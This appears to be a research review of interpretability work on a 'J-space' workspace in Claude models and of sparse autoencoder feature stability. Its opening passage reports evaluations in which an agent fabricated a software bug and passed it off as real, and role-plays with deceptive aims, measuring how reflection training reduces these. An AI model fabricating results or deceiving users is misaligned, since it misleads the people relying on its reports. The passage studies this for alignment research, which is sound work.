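If the J-space both represents what a model could say and guides its silent reasoning, training how the model answers when interrupted should also change its uninterrupted behavior. Gurnee and colleagues tested this on Haiku 4.5. They stopped the model partway through thousands of tasks, added a question asking it to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it to answer in line with a set of ethical principles. They rewarded only these reflections during training, and the later tests included no requests to reflect.

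One test used 27 long records of an agent that had failed to find a software bug and had made one up. The model had to summarise the agent's progress. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting it as real), training on honest reflections reduced the average score from 0.25 to 0.07. Training could have this effect with or without a workspace. But ablating the J-lens vectors for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the trained model's score to 0.22, while the untrained model's stayed at 0.25. Most of the improvement therefore depended on those directions.

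A second test used 100 role-plays with a deceptive aim in the instructions, and its result was less specific. Training reduced the deception score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablation raised it to 0.23. But ablation also raised the untrained model's score, from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the trained model's increase may be unrelated to the training.

### What a list of words leaves out

The lens has a vector only for concepts that are single tokens in the model's vocabulary. For example, "photosynthesis" shows up at best as the fragment "phot". Gurnee and colleagues tried to solve this by averaging the activations just before a word across many passages written to lead up to it. Using these vectors to swap Tchaikovsky for Beethoven changed the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, whereas swapping the first fragments of the names did not. Like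 the tuned lens, however, the new vectors sometimes show the answer before the steps that lead to it. Some ordinary readouts also contain words that the researchers can't make sense of.

They also can't predict which tasks will need the J-space. They suggest one could call a task automatic for a model if it doesn't need the J-space. This would settle the hard cases, but it would also make it true by definition that automatic tasks bypass the J-space. To make this a testable claim about the model, we need to identify automatic tasks in some other way, such as by how much practice the model has had with them.

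All these experiments used Claude models. Anthropic, which develops Claude, employs the researchers and does not publish the models' weights. Gurnee and colleagues have released their code and a version of the lens for open models, so others can look for the same effects in those models. Anthropic also invited outside experts to comment. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, say in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in response to their queries. This exchange probably improved the report, but it also makes their commentary less independent than a review of a finished paper.

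For the question of unity, the most important thing the readout omits is binding, or which concepts belong with which. A readout with "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how the three are related, and Gurnee and colleagues think the model may organise these contents in ways a list of words can't reveal. Two texts that pair the same colours and shapes differently might therefore give the same readout. The model would still need the pairings to answer questions about either text. It could keep them in the J-space in a form that the lens misses, or look them up at earlier tokens.

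## Whether the workspace found in language models is one unified thing

A J-lens readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" could come from a single store whose contents compete for limited space and reach later layers together. It could also come from three unrelated circuits that each make one of the words more likely. Swapping "spider" for "ant" doesn't distinguish between these possibilities, because the swap works whenever some later circuit reads the direction for "spider" or "ant", regardless of what happens to the other words.

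### Set, stream and workspace

Anthropic published three invited commentaries on its study together, in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One of them, by Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long, separates three claims that the word "workspace" can cover. Each adds something to the one above it:

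| Claim | What it adds | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged set | Some representations are available for report, reasoning and flexible use, and most are not | Swapping these changes many kinds of answer, and swapping others doesn't |
| Privileged stream | Shared mechanisms control how these representations enter or what they affect | New contents displace old ones, current contents influence what enters next, and damage to one mechanism disrupts them all |
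| Workspace in the theory's full sense | The stream connects specialised modules through a bottleneck and sends its contents to all of them | Separable modules that work in parallel and receive the same contents |

Butlin and colleagues think the study makes a strong case for a set. They see signs of a stream but aren't convinced there is one. To illustrate a mere set, they imagine a model in which some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and the two groups have little influence on each other. Such a model could pass most of the swap tests.

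They also distinguish the J-space from a hypothetical "W-space", the representations that would make up the model's real workspace if it has one. The J-space has separate vectors for "Dog", "DOG" and "chien", though the model may use one concept for all three. The W-space might also represent "sheepdog", which may not be a single token, and have separate representations for a dog that acts and a dog that is acted on, which would capture some of the binding that a list of words leaves out. Measurements of the J-space can therefore count one concept several times and miss others.

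### The privileged set and everything outside it

In another of the commentaries, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, says he is persuaded that models have what he calls a "cognitive space", a working memory for intermediate results. He reasons that a model that computes (3 + 4) × 2 in a single pass has to keep the 7 somewhere between layers. If many circuits can produce a concept and many can use it, it is efficient for them to share one direction for it, but a concept that only one circuit produces and only one other uses can have a private direction.

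This argument applies to each concept separately. It explains why "seven" and "France" should each have a consistent direction, but doesn't require them to compete or to travel by the same route. It therefore predicts a set of consistent directions, but leaves open whether the concepts form a single stream. Nanda's example of factual recall suggests that entry to the workspace isn't very selective. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts at the token "Jordan", before it's clear which ones it will need. If concepts had to compete for entry, the workspace would probably not take in every fact that might be useful later, though many of these facts may stay outside the J-space.

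Most of the activation lies outside the J-space. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that, at any workspace layer, the active J-lens vectors explain at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random directions. To find out what the rest represents, Gurnee and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a learned list of directions called features. Only a small fraction of these features aligned with the J-space. The others mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping.

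Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, Claude answered "unacceptable", and no word for "adjective" appeared in the J-lens readout. When they asked for the next word's part of speech, such words appeared in the readout at three positions in the same passage. Claude must have represented the part of speech in both cases, or it could not have chosen a suitable word. But the label entered the J-space only when they asked for it. They found the same pattern with the past tense.

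Most of the model's features aren't in the workspace, and the model can use a property without putting it there. When a label for the property does enter the workspace, it seems to be a second encoding of information the model already has, in a form suited to reporting. The two encodings can disagree, as they did when Claude identified the language of a Spanish passage as French but went on writing in Spanish.

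When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-lens directions while the model read ordinary documents, its predictions at most positions changed much less than they did on two-step questions. The exceptions often required an unstated fact about the context, such as the nationality of the botanist a species was named after. These results support the view that the J-space is a privileged set of directions useful for certain tasks, and that much competent processing happens outside it.

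### Do the contents form a stream?

The J-lens selects directions by their average effect on the words a model outputs later. Butlin and colleagues point out that such directions should also have large effects inside the model, even if each works through its own mechanism. Evidence that J-lens vectors form a stream therefore has to show that their contents interact or depend on something in common, not just that the vectors are unusually influential.

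The J-space seems to work as a workspace in a band of layers from about 38% to 92% of the model's depth. Below the band, readouts are mostly noise. Within it, they concentrate on a few words, and the top word tends to persist from one token position to the next. Above it, they switch to predicting the next token. The layers also form three blocks, and the relations among the J-lens vectors stay similar within each block.

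We would expect a stream to occupy a single band of layers, but the members of a mere set could occupy the same layers too. Persistence is also weak evidence of a stream, since a text about sharks usually stays about sharks for several words. All these measurements use the lens, so finding nothing in the early layers may mean only that the lens can't read them.

Gurnee and colleagues estimated how much the J-space contains at once by rebuilding each activation from more and more J-lens vectors, until adding another helped no more than adding a random direction. Within the band, this typically took about 25 vectors. Several vectors may represent different forms or aspects of one concept, so this number isn't a count of concepts.

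Researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and checked at each comma which words appeared in the top 25 of the readout. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read appeared in at least one layer, and this number stayed flat as the list grew. Any single layer showed only one or two. When all the words were animals, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including animals the model had not yet read, so the model was evidently representing the category rather than remembering the items.

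After eight animal words, a single colour word pushed most of the animals out of the readout. In lists of four 20-word blocks, words from each category persisted until the next category began, then disappeared within a few words. A change of subject, rather than the passage of time alone, cleared the readout. This kind of competition for entry would distinguish a stream from a set.

However, ranking alone can produce some of this displacement, because only 25 words can be in the top 25 at a given layer. If "shark" keeps a score of 5 while thirty colour words rise to 6, "shark" drops out of the count even though its score hasn't changed. A fall in the score of "shark" itself would be better evidence that the colours had displaced it. An experiment in which the model had to do two things at once provides some independent support. The model could represent two concepts at the same token, but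 it had difficulty doing multi-step arithmetic while representing another concept. This suggests that the two tasks draw on something limited, though Dehaene and Naccache, in the third commentary, describe the loss as moderate.

Even if the contents compete, they don't compete in one place, because each token position has its own residual stream. A text of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 small stores at every layer. A word that drops out of the readout at a comma's position is still represented at its own position, where attention can retrieve it. Human working memory has no comparable way to recover lost contents. If the model has a stream of contents, it is more like a series of small stores that pass contents to one another than a single store that lasts through the text.

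### Committing to one reading

In the brain, workspace theory predicts ignition, a sudden all-or-none commitment as a content enters the workspace. To look for something similar, Gurnee and colleagues blended two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". They filled the gap with a mixture of the two countries' initial vectors, in which the share of country A, α, ranged from 0 to 1. If *h*_α is the resulting activation at some layer, its position between the two pure cases is

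$$p(\alpha) = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\lVert h_1 - h_0\rVert^2}$$

The value *p* is 0 for pure B and 1 for pure A. In the early layers, *p* roughly followed the mixture, so a blend of 40% A gave a *p* of about 0.4. From about 38% of the way through the model, *p* stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them. Even for the most balanced blends, activations in individual sentences tended to end up close to one country or the other.

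The formula doesn't use the J-lens, so this is the best evidence that something changes in the model at the start of the band. But the whole activation switches to one country, and the switch becomes sharp only somewhat sooner in the part along the J-lens directions. The competition is also between two readings of one word, which a network could settle without a general store, using separate circuits for each word in the text. For example, if each layer squares the odds between the two countries, a blend with 40% of A starts at odds of 2 to 3 and reaches 256 to 6,561 after three layers, which reduces A's share to about 4%.

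The result fits a stream or a full workspace, but a mere set could also produce it. A more informative experiment would make unrelated contents compete, for example by testing whether a strong representation of a country keeps out a weak representation of a mood. Dehaene and Naccache propose showing a multimodal model an image at different contrasts. If the theory applies, the J-space should respond abruptly once the contrast passes some threshold, while earlier layers should respond gradually as it increases. They also suggest looking for interference between two concepts the model must hold at once.

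### Shared routes out of the J-space

If the J-space broadcasts its contents, later components should respond especially strongly to them. Gurnee and colleagues fed single directions into the next layer's MLP and measured the length of its output relative to that for random directions. For J-lens vectors, this ratio was about 1 before the band, rose to roughly 10 within it, and fell again near the end. For the directions in which individual MLP units write, it was about 1 throughout.

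A large output doesn't show how many units respond, because a hundred units that each respond with 1 give an output of length 10, and so does one unit that responds with 10. A separate analysis of the weights addresses this problem. It found that J-space directions connect to more units as well as more strongly. The concern about how the lens selects its directions remains.

Sparse autoencoder features provide a partial check, because the autoencoder finds them without the lens. The features most closely aligned with the J-space had the largest gains, which in some layers exceeded those of the J-lens vectors. But choosing features by their alignment with the lens partly reintroduces the same selection. The gain measurements therefore support the existence of a privileged set, but provide little evidence about whether its members share a mechanism.

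The attention heads offer better evidence of a shared mechanism. Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that copy J-lens vectors strongly and keep them distinguishable, so that the copy of "lightning" still resembles "lightning" more than it resembles other words. They called the top 1% of heads in the band "broadcast heads". The best heads for J-lens vectors scored well above the best heads for other kinds of direction, including randomly rotated J-lens vectors.

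They then removed the broadcast heads:

| Measure | Broadcast heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the top 25 readout words that remain, at the worst-affected layers | 67% | 86% |
| Positions where the most likely next token changes | 5% | 2% |

Removing the broadcast heads lowered the rate at which the model reported an injected concept from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing random heads did not. Removing the broadcast heads also made the model's language about experience flatter, by about a third as much as when Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest J-lens directions.

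A small group of heads thus seems to carry J-space contents from one position to another, as a stream requires. Butlin and colleagues find this inconclusive because each head's score is an average across vectors. Suppose there are ten vectors for numbers and ten for people. A head that copies all twenty at strength 1 has the same average as a head that copies the numbers at strength 2 and ignores the people. The top 1% of heads might therefore each serve a different part of the J-space.

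The report of an injected thought also depends on moving a word from the user's message to the model's reply, which these heads do well. The evidence would be more convincing if removing the same few heads disrupted arithmetic, planned rhymes and questions about countries all at once. For now, the heads are the strongest structural evidence for a stream, ahead of the word lists, but neither is conclusive.

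### A workspace in the full sense

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the specialised modules that a workspace is supposed to connect. Butlin and colleagues note that a language model may consist of many overlapping circuits that differ widely in complexity. If so, it is unclear what broadcasting to every module would mean, since many circuits would neither read the J-space nor belong to a module that does.

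The theory also requires the workspace's current contents to influence what enters next. The arithmetic readout, which goes from 21 to 42 to 49, shows that one item can determine the next, but not that the contents as a whole control entry. Nobody yet knows what puts a representation into the J-space. Butlin and colleagues don't object to Anthropic's use of the term "global workspace". They doubt that the textbook version of the theory accurately describes the human brain, so a model that lacks modules may differ from us less than it seems to.

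Dehaene and Naccache are more enthusiastic, and call the finding a "landmark in consciousness research". They see parallels in the J-space's limited capacity and broad connections, and in the division between deliberate reasoning and automatic processing. They are also struck that it emerged in training without anyone designing it. Their list of differences is nearly as long:

| Feature | In the brain, according to their theory | In the J-space |
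|---|---|---|
| Ignition | Sudden, competitive and all-or-none | Sharp commitment to one reading, with competition only partly tested |
| Capacity | Three or four items in most estimates of working memory | About 25 vectors, but far fewer distinct ideas |
| Recurrence | Loops keep a content active | A single pass through the layers, with no loops |
| Units | Special neurons with long connections | Directions across the same units that carry everything else |

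They suggest that the 25 vectors may amount to a single "state of mind", which would bring the J-space closer to the human bottleneck. They think layers may partly replace loops, since each layer can build on the last, and that a model also forms a loop when it reads its own output. Gurnee and colleagues make a similar point, but add that everything passing through this loop must be compressed into tokens. The lack of dedicated units matters least for unity, since a set of directions can store information even if no unit is dedicated to it.

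Some of the tests Dehaene and Naccache propose directly address whether the J-space keeps information available. In one, a sequence that begins with "violin" always ends with "river", with a varying number of distracting words in between. In preliminary results from Anthropic, removing the J-space made the model worse at producing the last word across longer gaps, but not when the two words were adjacent. Dehaene and Naccache also wonder whether a suitably divided model could have two J-spaces that sometimes disagree, like the hemispheres of a split-brain patient. If it could, we would learn whether the unity of the J-space depends on particular connections. Butlin and colleagues remain very uncertain whether any of these models is phenomenally conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to be that model.

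### Repeating the experiments on other models

Nanda and two colleagues repeated some of the experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weights model, with a lens averaged over only 25 texts. He regards the core claims as replicated, but the individual results were mixed. They used the lens to find intermediate concepts in multilingual prompts and in prompts with typing errors. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported, and the experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed. He thinks this could be due to mistakes in the replication or to the model being less capable.

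Qwen seemed to have two or three overlapping blocks of layers rather than one clean middle block, so the single band may be partly specific to Claude. On two-step questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, so Qwen didn't show the earlier effect that, in Claude, was evidence that the two vectors didn't merely resemble each other. Nanda suspects his questions were too easy to separate the two.

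Qwen's vocabulary also contains many Chinese tokens that express a whole phrase. Some that mean roughly "what does this mean?" appeared in the readout after ambiguous sentences. When the researchers pushed the activations away from these tokens, the model missed puns more often. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", for example, it praised the nutritional value of eggs. Removing the tokens' directions had little effect, so the finding is preliminary. But it illustrates the problem with equating the J-space and the W-space, because an English-based vocabulary might have no single token for the same state, and the lens would miss it.

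Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, quote their earlier results for the same Qwen model. Swaps gave the requested answer on 47 of 90 two-step questions and in 80 of 192 trials that asked different questions about the same concept. The second figure is close to Claude's 76 of 192, though their swap worked differently. But Qwen named an injected concept in none of 101 trials. At least on these tests, then, a model can reason with a concept without reporting it. A shared store might still serve both reasoning and reporting if Qwen simply hasn't learned to answer questions about injected thoughts.

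Their new study concerns Mamba models, which have no attention and so can't look back at earlier tokens. Each layer instead keeps a recurrent state that it updates at every token. Schematically,

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t$$

Here *x*ₜ is the layer's current input, *s*ₜ is its running summary of the text so far, and *y*ₜ is what it passes on. The models also have a residual stream at each token, so there are two places where a workspace could be. Wang and Reid built a J-lens for each and measured how reliably it revealed known intermediate concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1. These are some of the results for Mamba-2:

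| Task | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 |
| Order of operations | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 |

On two-step questions, combining the recurrent state and the residual stream did clearly better than using either alone, so each must reveal something that the other misses. On the other three tasks, the residual stream added little or nothing. In a question about the northern border of the state where the Space Needle stands, "Seattle" stayed at the top of the recurrent state's readout from the word "Needle" to the end. In the residual stream, "Seattle" dropped out of the top 100 while the model processed "its northern border", then came back. But in a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" appeared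 only in the residual stream, so there is no general rule that the recurrent state stores information while the residual stream reads it out.

The recurrent states also showed more words from long lists. On average, about seven words from the list ranked in the top five at some layer of Mamba-1 or Mamba-2, compared with 0.7 in Qwen's residual stream. A model that can't attend to earlier tokens has more need to carry words forward. But the number depends heavily on how many layers are searched. For Mamba-1, it rose from 0.3 to 7.5 when Wang and Reid searched all 63 layers instead of a few. When two countries were blended, the states also settled on one much less sharply than Claude did.

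Changing the workspace's contents gave weaker results than reading them. With Anthropic's form of swap, the three Mamba models tested gave the intended answer on only 6 or 7 of 90 two-step questions. A modified edit put the new concept among Mamba-2's five most likely next words in 333 of 335 trials. But on two-step questions, such edits often made a model say the new concept instead of using it to find the answer. For example, if the edit replaces Einstein with Newton and the question asks for the scientist's first name, the model should answer "Isaac" but may answer "Newton". The models have only 1.5 to 2.8 billion parameters and answered at most 27 of the 90 questions correctly before any edit, so their failures are weak evidence about larger models.

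One result is hard to reconcile with a single store, however. Editing only the recurrent state of Mamba-3 produced the requested answer on 16 of 90 questions, but editing the state and the residual stream together produced it on none. If both reflected a single store, changing them consistently should have worked at least as well as changing one. The joint edit may have been too strong, since Wang and Reid did not match the sizes of the changes. A test with matched sizes would show whether the state and the residual stream interfere with each other.

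## Whether a network's features form one fixed list

The J-lens takes its list of concepts from a model's vocabulary. Sparse dictionary learning instead searches a large collection of activation vectors for a list of directions, so that it can rebuild each vector from only a few of them. If the network has one fixed list of features, a good search should find it, and a second search should find the same list.

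### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

If the columns of a matrix *D* are the listed directions and *z* contains their strengths on one input, the sum from the first section becomes *x* ≈ *Dz*, leaving out the constant offset. In the simplest version, training looks for the *D* and the non-negative *z* that minimise

$$\lVert x - Dz\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first part is the squared error, and the second charges a price λ for every unit of strength. Suppose the list contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the price is 1, and the activation is (3, 4):

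| Strengths | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Total strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 0 | (3, 4) | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| 0, 0, 5 | (3, 4) | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0, 4.5 | (2.7, 3.6) | 0.25 | 4.5 | 4.75 |

The first two solutions are exact, but the second has a lower penalty because it uses one entry instead of two. The third has an even lower penalty, although it is slightly inaccurate. If many activations point along (0.6, 0.8), training favors giving that direction its own entry, whether or not the network treats it as a unit. An entry in the learned list is therefore not necessarily a feature of the network.

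Neuroscientists applied this idea to natural images in the 1990s. Its use for listing the features of language models goes back mainly to Bricken and colleagues (2023), whose sparse autoencoder computes *z* from *x* in a single step with a small encoder. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat it as one of three versions of the same method:

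| Method | What it reads | What it tries to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | An activation vector | The same vector |
| Transcoder | The input to a component, such as an MLP | That component's output |
| Crosscoder | Activation vectors from several layers or models, joined end to end | The same joined vector |

A transcoder's entries describe what a component does, while an autoencoder's describe what one place in the network contains. A crosscoder learns one list of features for several places at once. In the earlier example, a network stores "plural" as (1, 0) in a low layer and (0, 1) in a middle layer. Two separate autoencoders would each find an entry for "plural", but nothing would link the two entries. A crosscoder takes the joined vector (1, 0, 0, 1) as input and can give it a single entry, so layers can share a list of features even if they encode those features differently.

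The claim that a network has one fixed list of features is stronger than the claim that a list of features is useful. For the stronger claim to hold, the same list must describe the activations on every input, and it should not depend on the autoencoder's random starting point, number of entries, or type.

### Two runs, two lists

An autoencoder starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the output of one MLP in Pythia 160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order and changing only the seed. Each autoencoder learned a list of 32,768 entries. The order of entries is arbitrary, so Paulo and Belrose paired the two lists one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible.

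They counted an entry as shared if it had the same partner by encoder weights, which determine when an entry is active, and by decoder directions, which determine what it adds to the sum. Both comparisons also had to give a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of at most about 45 degrees. Only 42% of the entries passed. For Llama 3 8B, with lists of about 131,000 entries, 30% passed.

Some of the entries without a partner were interpretable. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and a language model given this description predicted where it was active with a score of 0.865 out of 1. Its nearest match in the other run, with a similarity of 0.10, concerned characters inside longer words. With nine runs, about 35% of a run's entries appeared in no other run. This share fell slowly as runs were added, apparently towards a level above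 zero.

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 entries. On average, an entry had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This is much higher than 42%, but this study compared only decoder directions, and it used a different model and shorter lists. Just over half the entries were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of runs, while about 10% were unstable and reappeared in at most 5%.

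Gerasimov and colleagues found that removing stable entries harmed the reconstruction of activations and the prediction of the next token far more than removing unstable ones, even though they removed four unstable entries for every stable one because unstable entries were active less often. So two runs can produce many different entries and still share most of what affects the model's predictions. Descriptions of unstable entries often mentioned pieces of words or punctuation, while those of stable entries more often mentioned phrases and broader groups of meanings.

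How much they disagree also depends on the rule that decides which entries are active. A ReLU autoencoder penalizes strength, as in the formula above. TopK keeps a fixed number of the highest strengths and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU sets a strength to zero unless it exceeds a threshold learned for that entry. Explained variance measures accuracy and is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always giving the average activation.

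| Rule | Active entries per token | Explained variance | Stable entries | Unstable entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 0.833 | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The last two rows have the same accuracy on the same layer, but TopK has three times as many unstable entries. The network is the same in both cases, so at least this difference must come from the method. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% of the TopK entries were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

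High agreement doesn't always mean that two autoencoders have learned much. If they start from the same random directions and training hardly moves them, their lists will match anyway. Paulo and Belrose learned that a widely used collection of autoencoders for Gemma 2 models had used one seed throughout, which probably helped other researchers match entries between layers. *Aligned Training* (2026) makes a similar criticism of archetypal autoencoders, which tie their entries to examples in the data, and attributes their stability to shared starting points. The paper's own training method also raised agreement between seeds, in lists of about 65,000 entries for Gemma 2 2B.

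### Longer lists and missing lions

The number of entries is another arbitrary choice. Leask and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether any size gives a "canonical" list of features, meaning one that is unique, complete and made of features that can't be broken down further. They moved entries from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. Some could replace similar entries already there, but others improved the smaller autoencoder when added, so its list must have been incomplete.

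They then tested the larger lists by training a second autoencoder on the first one's directions instead of on activations. These directions were often combinations of entries from a smaller autoencoder. The small lists therefore leave out some features, and the large ones include combinations of features.

A sparse autoencoder's training objective encourages entries for combinations of properties. Suppose the network represents "red" as (1, 0) and "square" as (0, 1), so a red square is (1, 1). With one entry for each property, the strengths are 1 and 1, for a total of 2. A single entry for red squares, with direction (0.71, 0.71), needs a strength of only 1.41 and uses one active entry instead of two. If red squares are common and the list has room, a sparse method will tend to add this entry. In Thorpe's example of four colours and four shapes, the network could use eight units, one for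 each colour and each shape, while the autoencoder learns something closer to sixteen entries, one for each combination. An entry for red squares is therefore poor evidence that the network has a separate unit for them.

Feature splitting occurs when one general entry in a small list becomes several specific ones in a larger list. *A is for Absorption* (2024) looked for splitting in autoencoders for Gemma 2 models, using the first letters of words. It trained a simple classifier to recognise words beginning with a given letter from the single best entry, then from the best two, and so on. Accuracy for "L" rose sharply with the second entry, which indicates that "starts with L" had split, while for "N" one entry worked about as well as two.

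A related problem, feature absorption, leaves unpredictable gaps in when a general entry activates. Suppose a list has an entry for "starts with L" and another for the word "lion". The autoencoder can reconstruct "lion" equally well with one fewer active entry by adding the L direction to the "lion" entry and switching "starts with L" off for that word. Anyone using "starts with L" as a detector will then miss the word "lion", even though the entry's description looks correct on most other words. *A is for Absorption* found that this was more common in autoencoders with longer lists and fewer active entries.

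Absorption doesn't seem to explain most of the disagreement between seeds. Paulo and Belrose point out that absorption increases with longer training and fewer active entries, but both changes made their runs agree more. All the runs could learn the same entry that includes "lion" and "starts with L", because the objective rewards it. Agreement between runs therefore rules out some accidents of training, but not errors common to all runs.

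### Features that need a plane

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels et al., 2024) reports features that need two directions, unlike those discussed so far, which each have one. It found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. It also found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to do sums like "two days after Monday".

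On a circle of seven equally spaced days, each is about 51 degrees from the next, so adding two days means turning by about 103 degrees. A single direction can't represent this. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, both score 0.62 along the direction for Monday, so distinguishing them requires the whole plane.

An autoencoder can still describe such a circle, in more than one way. It could use seven directions, one for each day, with one active at a time, or the three directions from the first section, spaced 120 degrees apart, with one or two active for each day. Both lists rebuild all seven days exactly. The first has fewer active entries, while the second needs fewer entries in total, so the outcome may depend on how many entries the autoencoder has available and on its starting weights.

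This may partly explain why seeds disagree. Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial 32-dimensional activations from 100 known features. Of these, 80 pointed in unrelated directions and 20 lay in one plane. The autoencoders found the 80 almost perfectly in every run. The runs also found similar planes, but an entry for the plane recurred in only about a quarter of the runs and often matched none of the 20 true directions well.

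Gerasimov and colleagues also found that, in GPT-2, the unstable entries from one run occupied much the same region of activation space as those from another. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the artificial case, because the region covers around 60% of the dimensions. Any region of that size contains, on average, 60% of a random vector's squared length, so only agreement above that level is informative. They don't claim that this explanation applies to every unstable entry.

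Whether the model represents the days of the week as a circle is disputed. Researchers have taken vectors that fall between two days as a sign that the model represents a continuous position around the circle. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) considers whether the preceding text instead shifts all seven days together and happens to push one of them into a gap. To distinguish these explanations, it collected tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday and replaced only that last word with each of the seven days in turn. Seven entries in the feature list may be the right description if the days are separate spokes, but they hide a single feature if the positions between days mean something.

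Planes are a problem for a list made up only of directions, but a fixed list of features could include both. A network might have one list that contains "sentiment" as a direction and "day of the week" as a plane. A method that can only return directions would then give a different answer each time it was run, even though the network's list stayed the same.

### What an autoencoder assumes

*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that every autoencoder has a built-in assumption about how concepts are arranged. An entry in a ReLU or JumpReLU autoencoder is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a concept only if such a boundary separates that concept from everything else. Suppose a network represents low, medium and high temperatures as lengths 1, 2 and 3 along one direction. An entry with a threshold of 1.5 is active for both medium and high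 temperatures, and no threshold picks out medium alone.

TopK autoencoders compare entries with each other, which lets them separate concepts by angle even where flat boundaries fail. But they use the same number of active entries for every input, so an autoencoder set to two active entries has the wrong number for concepts that need one direction or three.

Hindupur and colleagues tested these predictions on artificial data and on activations from real models. They report that autoencoders missed concepts that didn't fit the assumptions built into them, and that a new design called SpaDE, which allows for both curved boundaries and concepts of different sizes, found some that the others missed. They conclude that no single architecture is universal. This explains why different methods return different lists, but it assumes that there are concepts with a definite arrangement for the right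 method to find.

Tang and colleagues assume that a network has a fixed list of sparse features, each with its own direction. They show that even under this assumption, many different learned lists can reconstruct the activations perfectly, and some contain none of the true features.

A small case shows how this can happen. Suppose the true features are (1, 0) and (0, 1), only one of them is active at a time, and the autoencoder may use two entries at once. It learns the directions

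$$d_1 = \left(\tfrac{2}{3},\,-\tfrac{1}{3}\right), \qquad d_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{3},\,\tfrac{2}{3}\right)$$

and encodes the first feature with strengths 2 and 1, and the second with strengths 1 and 2. Then 2*d*₁ + *d*₂ = (1, 0) and *d*₁ + 2*d*₂ = (0, 1). The error is zero, but neither entry matches a true feature, and both entries are active for both.

Allowing only one active entry would rule out this solution. But the pressure to use fewer entries also produces the compound for red squares and the gap for lions, so stricter sparsity can't fix every case. Tang and colleagues show that absorption arises naturally when some concepts are special cases of others.

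Training can also stop at a solution that isn't the best. In one of their examples, a single entry responds to both features and rebuilds each as (½, ½), while the second entry is never active. Adjusting only the encoder or only the directions doesn't reduce the error, so training may stay there. They propose fixing some entries in advance to directions that researchers already know, and report that this improved recovery of the others. Their proofs mostly cover the case where two features are hardly ever active together, which doesn't match real text well.

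### Comparison with random directions

A list that captures a network's features should do much better than a random one. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) first tested four kinds of autoencoder on artificial activations with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When all the features were equally common, TopK found 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that fixes the average number of active entries per input rather than the exact number, found only 3, even though it explained 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

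They then turned to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, where nobody knows the true features. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three that they had restricted. One kept its random decoder directions throughout training, another kept its random encoder weights, and a "soft-frozen" one could move each decoder direction only slightly, to a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with where it started. These are some of their results for Gemma:

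| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance (JumpReLU) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Changing one fact and leaving others alone (BatchTopK) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

The soft-frozen version also scored 0.88 for how well short descriptions predicted when its entries were active, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained one. In another test, a classifier had to recognise a concept, such as a text's topic or sentiment, from the single best entry. At one setting it scored 0.70 with either fully trained or random directions, while guessing would score 0.50. With more than 70,000 entries to choose from, at least one is likely to fit by luck.

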